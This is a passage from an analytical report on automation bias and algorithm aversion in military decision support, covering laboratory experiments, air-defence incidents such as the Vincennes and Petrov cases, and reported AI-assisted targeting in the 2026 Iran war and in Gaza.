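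The bias can also go in the opposite direction. When a government heeds a warning and the enemy calls off its attack, there is no disaster to investigate, so famous cases probably make leaders look worse at using forecasts than they are.

Some of the best-known stories may not be true. Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's article in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, points out that Nikita Khrushchev probably never banged his shoe on the table at the United Nations. Miles notes that there are so few nuclear crises to study that a new account of one can change the overall picture. If he is right about Able Archer, one of the most cited near-misses of the Cold War was hardly a crisis.

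A fair test of the Iran wargames would need every prediction the players wrote down, right or wrong, with its date and probability. Ewers and Tabatabai come closest to this with a list of hits and misses, though they too compiled it after the war had started. Their list suggests that the experts predicted well but were far from infallible.

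## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Experimenters avoid the historian's problem of missing records of false warnings, because they can decide in advance whether advice will be right, show it to hundreds of people and count how often they follow it. Researchers have done this with simulated cockpits since the 1990s, and more recently with soldiers and simulated air strikes. Some studies found that people trust machines too much and others found that people trust them too little, partly because the studies counted different things.

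### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at an airliner that the system has labelled as a bomber. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by overlooking troop movements in a satellite picture. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same.

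People can also make poor decisions by ignoring good advice. Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

Psychologists have proposed several causes of automation bias. Checking a machine's answer takes effort, so busy people accept it instead of looking for evidence themselves. They may also feel less responsible when a machine shares the task. Their trust also grows with each correct answer, so they see less reason to check the next one. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who use a highly reliable system may therefore be the least prepared for its first serious mistake.

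### Reasonable reliance

Following a machine is often the right choice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example from the US Navy, which tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can.

Suppose an operator is right 65% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a machine is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the operator is right in 0.65 × 0.25, or about 16% of cases, and only the machine is right in 0.35 × 0.75, or about 26%. When they disagree, the machine is therefore right about 62% of the time, so an operator with no other information should follow the machine's advice. That advice will sometimes be wrong, and an investigator who looked only at those cases would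 mistake the operator's reasonable choice for automation bias.

To separate bias from reasonable reliance, researchers have to record each person's answer before giving advice, randomize whether the advice is right, and provide enough evidence to check it. Giving some participants the same advice from a human shows whether people distrust machines or just dislike changing their minds. Participants also need a way to learn how accurate the adviser is. Studies discussed in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* found that people trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones.

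### The cockpit simulations

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Participants did a simplified flying task that included monitoring instruments, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and others without one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) quotes the main result, that people without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with the aid missed events it had not pointed out, and followed its instructions when these contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct. This is good evidence of bias, because the participants had a better source of information available.

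In 2000, the same researchers tested some of the proposed causes. Automation bias fell when they made participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, which suggests that a weak sense of responsibility is part of the problem. They traced omission errors to lapses in attention, and commission errors to a failure to consider other information combined with a belief that the aid had better judgement.

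In another experiment that year, they found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. A headquarters therefore cannot assume that a second officer looking at the same screen will catch the machine's mistakes.

### Nine thousand people and an aircraft-spotting task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment on a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had a limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

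In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", and could then change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was correct. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

They also measured how much each person knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much they had used it. The table gives the estimated chance that a person would switch answers after receiving AI advice.

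| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot use it about as much as they should.

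The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a 25% switching rate could reflect over-reliance or sensible use of help. The differences are also modest, and the high end is based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. More convincing evidence comes from a separate analysis of people who had done badly in practice. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

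Other factors also had modest effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and harder images raised it by 3.5 points. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

The participants were members of the public, not officers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because fairly junior personnel would do such a task. But on average participants correctly identified only 53% of the practice aircraft, barely better than guessing. Many of them therefore had much better reason to want advice than a trained aircraft spotter would.

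### Random advice on simulated strikes

People changed their minds more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had shown enemies, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot's opinion contradicted theirs at random half the time.

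| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their answers 68% of the time when a humanoid robot disagreed with them and 65% of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

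In the aircraft experiment, people switched in 23% of rounds overall, far below these rates, but that figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with their first answer. Random advice on a yes-or-no question agrees about half the time, and almost nobody switches then. If nearly all the switches followed disagreement, people changed their minds in about 46% of disagreements, which is much closer to Holbrook's figures.

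Whether Holbrook's participants were biased depends on what they could have known. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Someone who believes the robot is better should usually defer to it when they disagree. The participants' mistake was believing this without evidence, since the robot had warned them that it could be wrong and nobody told them which answers were correct.

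Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have become suspicious because the robot disagreed so often. But a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a 65% accurate person in about 38% of trials, or four or five of the 12. The random robot disagreed in about six, and few people would notice the difference.

The experiments show that people readily trust an unfamiliar machine when a task is too hard for them to check its advice. Many changed their answers on the machine's advice without being convinced. In the first experiment, those who did so were on average 49% confident before the change and 48% afterwards. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military targeting, and their participants were students and members of the public.

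### Cadets and Israeli military personnel

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, when participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
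|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also switched more often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

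Kahn and colleagues think military education helps to explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The surveys were three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in between. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% in the other survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but only a trial that trained some cadets and not others could show how much the training helped.

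The third row of the table probably overstates algorithm aversion, which appears strong in both groups. The cadets had five easy rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 520 easy rounds with advice. The study counts 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It also treats everyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice. A cadet who was right at first, received correct advice and kept the same answer would therefore count as averse.

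An Israeli study offers clearer evidence of aversion. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

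This result is important because the participants were military personnel and the system was realistic. But the lower approval rate does not show that people used the machine's information badly, since refusing a strike is not necessarily a mistake and they may have been right to be more careful. The participants also knew that nobody would die and that no commander was waiting for more targets. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

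### Advice about values and advice from chatbots

Machine advice can also influence what people consider acceptable. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months working with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary war in which they could save all the civilians but lose about 6 million lives, save all the soldiers but lose about 4 million, or choose one of three compromises.

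When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original choice. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers because the researchers kept asking. The robot and the human had very similar effects. No later event can show which choice was correct, so a commander could not use an adviser's good forecasting record to decide whether to take this kind of advice.

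People can find a language model convincing without changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. A donation is very different from a military decision, but the result is a reason for caution about surveys that measure only trust. One such survey, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their answers cannot show how often they would follow a wrong recommendation.

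People may also trust a technology because it offers what they want. Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes a wargame that put players on the brink of nuclear war and gave them a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system. The rules made clear that the weapon's effects were uncertain, but players tended to ignore the uncertainty, especially those who knew little about nuclear strategy. Leaders in several of the historical cases also preferred the forecast that suited their plans.

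### How a good aid can fail in a new crisis

A team's accuracy depends on both the machine's accuracy and how well people catch its errors. Suppose that people are right 80% of the time when they work alone, and that they always accept correct advice. If the aid's accuracy is a and people correct a share c of its errors, then

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × c.

| | People correct 80% of the aid's errors | People correct 30% of the aid's errors |
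|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions, aid 90% accurate | 98% | 93% |
| New kind of crisis, aid 60% accurate | 92% | 72% |

In familiar conditions, even the less careful team is far better than people alone, so its commander has little reason to worry. But in a new kind of crisis, the same team is right only 72% of the time and would do better without the machine. People who correct 30% of the machine's errors do better without it once its accuracy falls below about 71%.

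The assumption that people always accept correct advice is generous. If people rejected 20% of correct advice and still corrected 80% of the aid's errors, a team with a 90% accurate aid would be right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 80% of the time, no better than people without the aid. The 98% in the table is therefore a best case, in which people know when to trust the machine.

In practice, people may have to use one rule for every disagreement with a machine, such as always deferring to it. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and their errors are unrelated to the machine's. They disagree with a 90% accurate aid in 26% of cases, and the aid is right in about 69% of these. If the aid's accuracy falls to 60%, they disagree in 44% of cases, and the aid is right in only about 27% of them. People who learned to defer in normal times would then be following the wrong rule.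 The rise in disagreements could warn them, but only if they form their own opinions before seeing the aid's answer.

Horowitz expects whole armed forces to go through similar changes over time, first trusting a new technology too much, then too little after accidents disappoint them, and finally about the right amount as they gain experience. He has no data on military AI to support this theory. As an example of too little trust, he cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who were slow to adopt repeating rifles that worked well. He also suggests that a little too much distrust could be useful in detecting missile attacks, because officers would be less likely to believe a false alarm. The table gives all errors equal weight, but a false alarm that starts a nuclear war is far worse than a few minutes spent checking a real alarm.

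### Remedies and their measured effects

Training helps, but perhaps not with both kinds of error. In their experiment with crews, Skitka and colleagues warned some participants about automation bias and the mistakes it causes, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) instead exposed people to occasional failures of a decision aid during training. These people later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the experiment had only 24 participants. Letting officers see a system fail is probably better preparation than a lecture, especially if the practice includes cases in which the system gives no warning.

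Displaying uncertainty has had mixed results. Cadets responded to a description of how well an adviser had been tested, while young members of the public did not. Such a description covers the system in general, but an operator also needs to know how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) showed participants a model's confidence in each of its predictions of people's incomes. Participants were better at adjusting their trust, but their final decisions were no more accurate. A confidence figure can also be wrong when an operator would need it most, in a crisis unlike anything in the system's training data.

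Explanations make people more willing to use machine advice, but this helps only if the advice is good. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between human and machine advice. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations. But Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that in civilian tasks, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Buyers should therefore ask whether explanations help users reject bad advice, as well as whether users like them.

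Holbrook's participants decided before seeing the advice and still gave way in most disagreements, so deciding first is not enough by itself. Neither Holbrook's experiments nor the aircraft experiments included a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether deciding first helped at all. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) did make such a comparison in a task about planning healthy meals. Making people think first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced over-reliance compared with only giving them explanations. People disliked the most effective designs, which could be a problem for an army that wants its officers to use the system. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sets out a forecasting experiment in which some participants must enter a code within a time limit to see a machine's advice. This design can separate people's willingness to seek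 advice from their willingness to follow it.

A person's first answer is more useful if the procedure preserves it. The hybrid confirmation tree does this because the first person never has the chance to defer to the machine. The second person, who breaks ties, should also judge the evidence before learning the machine's recommendation. Otherwise, the arrangement may fail in the same way as the two-person crews.

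Even a well-trained operator can only weigh the options on the screen. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts classic automation bias, in which a commander sees several targets and gives too much weight to the machine's choice, with systems that remove some options before the commander sees them. If software sorts 300 intelligence reports and displays 20, an officer could judge all 20 perfectly and still miss a warning among the other 280. To find such errors, staff could regularly read a random sample of the reports the software left out.

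## The record of decision support and air defence systems in use

Accident investigators cannot control the advice that people received, as experimenters can. They can usually establish the events from radar recordings, radio logs and system files, and compare what people did with the procedures in force, but they seldom learn what an operator was thinking. A soldier who fired because the screen showed an enemy missile may have trusted the screen blindly, or may have checked the other evidence and reached the same wrong answer. Later testimony is unreliable because witnesses by then know who died and who may be blamed. Journalists can uncover facts that an armed force would rather hide, but their sources often have reasons to blame a colleague, a commander or the software.

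### Patriot and Aegis

Some of the best-documented cases come from air defence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the US Army's Patriot system with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems follow aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to them. They identify each radar track from its position, speed and electronic emissions, and from its reply to a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer. Each system offers nearly the same range of automation:

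1. Operators identify each track and decide whether to fire.
2. The software identifies tracks, and operators decide whether to fire.
3. The software also picks out the threats, and operators decide whether to fire.
4. The software fires at anything that meets set criteria unless an operator stops it.

Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. A day later an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. In April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

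The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to the IFF query, probably because its equipment had failed, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

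In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced the shootdowns to a chain of failures, "some human and some machine". It faulted Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered threats. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a threat, about four of Patriot's 13 targets would have been friendly aircraft.

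Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave crews little time to react. Critics said the training relied on rote drills. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, although government auditors had found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of its engagements in that war. Kahn and her co-authors argue that the guidance, training and reputation together taught crews to trust the system without question. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was not in fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified track.

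This is good evidence that the Army encouraged automation bias, but weaker evidence that the bias caused each death. The Tornado's crew would have been in danger even if the battery's operators had been sceptical, because the software's label and the missing IFF reply both indicated a threat and the operators had little time to look for other evidence.

The Navy gives people a larger role. Several trained sailors help identify each track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might not be working and told them to have other aircraft look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and the contact had not replied correctly, they were to assume it was an enemy. Sailors who followed this rule could shoot down an airliner even if they distrusted the equipment.

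Two organisations can use very similar machines quite differently. The comparison does not establish which approach is safer, because the services face different threats and nobody has published how many correct and incorrect decisions each one makes.

### The Vincennes and Petrov

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. The airliner was climbing and sending a civilian signal. Aegis recorded this correctly, but crew members reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

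Navy investigators attributed much of the error to stress and to the crew interpreting the data to fit the attack they expected. The equipment may have contributed too. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to work it out from changing numbers on a smaller screen. Later analysts noted that the system also gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the distant aircraft's data instead.

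In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from new Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more, with high confidence. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

In interviews years later, Petrov explained that he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radars. The low base rate of attacks supported his doubts. If the chance of an American strike on any given night was 1 in 100,000 and the satellites gave a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, an alarm meant only about a 1% chance of attack. But Petrov also said he had thought the odds were about even, and the lack of radar confirmation meant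 little in the first minutes, when missiles would still have been out of range. His superiors had other sources to consult, so a different report from him would not necessarily have led to war.

| Case | Machine's output | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Wrong | Rejected it | No retaliation |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Largely right | Misread it | 290 deaths |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Wrong | Accepted it | 2 deaths |
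| Patriot and Iraqi missiles, 2003 | Right | Accepted it | At least 8 of 9 missiles destroyed |

A general rule to trust the machine would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm in Petrov's bunker. Such famous cases also do not show which kind of error is more common.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven is a decision support system made by the American software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how it combines satellite images, radar data, reports from human sources and other intelligence in one program. It can suggest targets and help staff rank them, choose munitions and estimate fuel. Officers can then plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

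Image-recognition models, one of several kinds of software used in decision support, look for objects such as vehicles. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and was below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The figures are old for this technology, and they do not separate missed objects from false identifications. They also cover only object identification, and correctly identifying a building may not show who uses it.

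Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents. Albergotti's sources thought these models were a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The two accounts may describe the same process, in which Claude summarises reports and other parts of Maven turn the results into a list of targets. A summary can still influence which targets reach the list, for instance by leaving out an analyst's doubt.

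Maven grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with software for analysing drone video, and it has spread quickly. In May 2025 the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it had more than 20,000 active users. NATO bought its own version for its operational headquarters the same year.

### The 2026 Iran campaign

Senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

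The armed forces have not published how long people spent reviewing each target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the review time cannot be worked out from that rate. Staff had compiled many of the targets over years, and Albergotti's sources describe a further human check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 100 reviewers split 1,000 targets between them and each worked ten hours, they could spend an hour on each target, while ten reviewers could spend six minutes.

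The number of strikes is also a poor measure of whether they helped to win the war. By July the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Yet Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military success, which Maven was not designed to measure.

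### The Minab school strike

On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. Turse's early account in *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. No final official American count is available.

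The intended target was apparently a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard next to the school. Satellite images from 2013 showed the two in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. Just Security adds that the school no longer had watchtowers, and that it had blue and pink walls and a playing field marked out on its tarmac. The school had also been online for years. Yet the data the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied to CENTCOM still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers reportedly used them without checking them against recent images.

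An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its label, and such reviews add little if each reviewer reads the same old entry.

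Old entries on a target list become risky even when buildings seldom change use. Suppose 200 targets have gone ten years without a check, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of becoming a civilian site. About ten of them would then be wrong. Faster planning software could allow an armed force to strike all ten before anyone found the errors, although the software would not have caused them.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed the databases' warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), which retells CNN's findings for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes how Pentagon leaders pressed staff for targets in the last days before the war. Analysts updated entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other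 urgent threats first, and left many lower-priority entries unchanged.

That order of work was understandable, since a mobile launcher can move within the hour. But the school remained in the low-priority group, and its site was struck on the first day anyway. The warnings may also have been too common to be useful. If nearly every Iranian target carries a notice that its data need updating, the notice does not help a commander find the one that is now a school. Delaying strikes on every target without a recent check would have solved this, but it would have meant fewer strikes on the first day.

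### Human error and the role of software

In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. In their account, analysts had missed changes in the images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter this information in the database. They argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can search far more material. A search of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list.

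The sources make a good case that the false label existed before Maven used it. A similar error happened in 1999, long before language models, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on faulty maps and outdated databases. The sources' claim about what AI would have done is more speculative. A program told to compare the list with current maps might have found the school, but one that ranked entries from the database would have repeated the label.

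O'Connor notes that other media reports mention over-reliance on AI alongside the old data and ignored warnings. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not rule out automation bias, because the Patriot crews in semi-automatic mode also made the final decision. To establish automation bias at Minab, investigators would need to know what the screen showed, what other evidence the reviewers had and why they approved the strike. The bypassed warnings point to a different failure, in which people disregarded the computer's output.

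Software could have contributed to the error even if nobody trusted it blindly. Planning a strike used to take long enough that staff had some chance to notice a problem. When software shortens the planning, checking becomes the slowest step, and leaders who want more targets will press staff to shorten that too. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing tasks. This explanation fits the reported pressure at CENTCOM. It would be stronger if the Pentagon released review times and error rates for fast and slow campaigns, because commanders can also rush a list typed by hand.

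Staffing may matter as much as software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades, and that he was already struggling to fill targeting posts in 2017. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm. That programme called for current maps of where civilians were. Former officials believe it would have saved lives, though nobody can show that it would have caught this entry.

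### The official inquiry

Within a week of the strike, an initial damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. Analysts, usually from the DIA, would normally then review all the relevant images and intelligence, but commanders had not ordered this review by early July. Cohen's sources saw no reason it could not run alongside the separate investigation the Pentagon announced in March. A US official told him the investigation was meant to replace the review.

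An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted that investigation's findings in April. CENTCOM then kept the report, and the official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. President Trump said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The same month, Senator Kaine (2026), a Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary to ask what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and why the school had stayed on the list. By late November, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

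The legality of the strike can be assessed without knowing whether software proposed the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Both conclusions concern what the attackers should have checked.

The secrecy also hinders the military. According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers while other commanders were still planning strikes on Iran. Those commanders could not learn from the mistake, and developers outside the small group could not use it to improve the software.

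### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed allegations about human review of machine-made target lists concern Israel's war in Gaza. In 2023 and 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, described two systems from interviews with Israeli intelligence personnel, most of them anonymous. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, by his account, scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

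Six intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. The army reportedly allowed staff to use Lavender's lists widely after a check of several hundred cases found that the system was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man.

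If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. As with the alarms for rare wars, Lavender could have made that many mistakes even with a low error rate. Gaza had roughly 1.1 million adults, so 3,700 would be fewer than 0.4% of those who were not militants. The reported check on a person's sex would have caught very few of these mistakes, because a wrongly marked man would pass it.

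The Israeli military disputed this account and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and Israeli orders. It had earlier acknowledged that Gospel helps produce targets quickly, and said the aim was for Gospel's recommendations to match a person's identification.

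This disagreement is partly about labels, since a program that cross-references sources can also produce a ranked list of people. The factual dispute is whether officers carried out the independent examination that the rules required. Outsiders cannot confirm the figures of 20 seconds and 90% because they have neither the logs nor the list. Both accounts may be accurate, if the officers were describing one unit's practice and the military was describing its written orders.

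### When human review works as a check

At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A reviewer can stop a mistake only with enough time to examine the target, information from a different source than the recommendation, and the authority to refuse. If each of these conditions is met for 70% of targets, independently of the others, all three are met for only about 34% of targets.

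A second source might have saved the school, but extra time alone would not have if every reviewer had spent it reading the same database. Some targeting experts want software to check each target against services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This is a good use for AI because an analyst could resolve a false alarm in a few minutes, while a correct one could save a school. The check needs to be separate from the system that proposes targets, and it would miss any civilian use that no map records.

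Authority is harder to observe, because nearly every armed force can point to a rule that lets people object. Petrov could report a false alarm directly to his superiors. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 could write a note, but the target stayed on the list. An armed force could suspend a target after such a note until a named officer resolved it. Commanders in a hurry would find this inconvenient, and some valid targets would escape.

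Armed forces could also measure whether their reviewers catch errors. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into the scans that baggage screeners see, and count how many the screeners find. A headquarters could do the same in exercises by adding schools and clinics with outdated military labels to a target list. A unit that approved nearly all of them would not be checking targets effectively, however detailed its rules on human control. The test should also include many valid targets, since a reviewer who rejected everything would reject all the schools and clinics too.

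A Patriot crew can do none of this in the minute it may have before a missile arrives. For such weapons, people have to do most of the checking before the battle, when they choose the firing mode, decide what counts as a threat and set the areas where the system may shoot.

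## Human judgement and the directives machines carry out

When a Patriot battery fires automatically, its software applies choices that people made before the battle. Many writers on military AI conclude that people must always make such choices, however good machines become at forecasting. Several arguments support that conclusion, and better machines would weaken some more than others.

### Cheaper prediction and scarcer judgement

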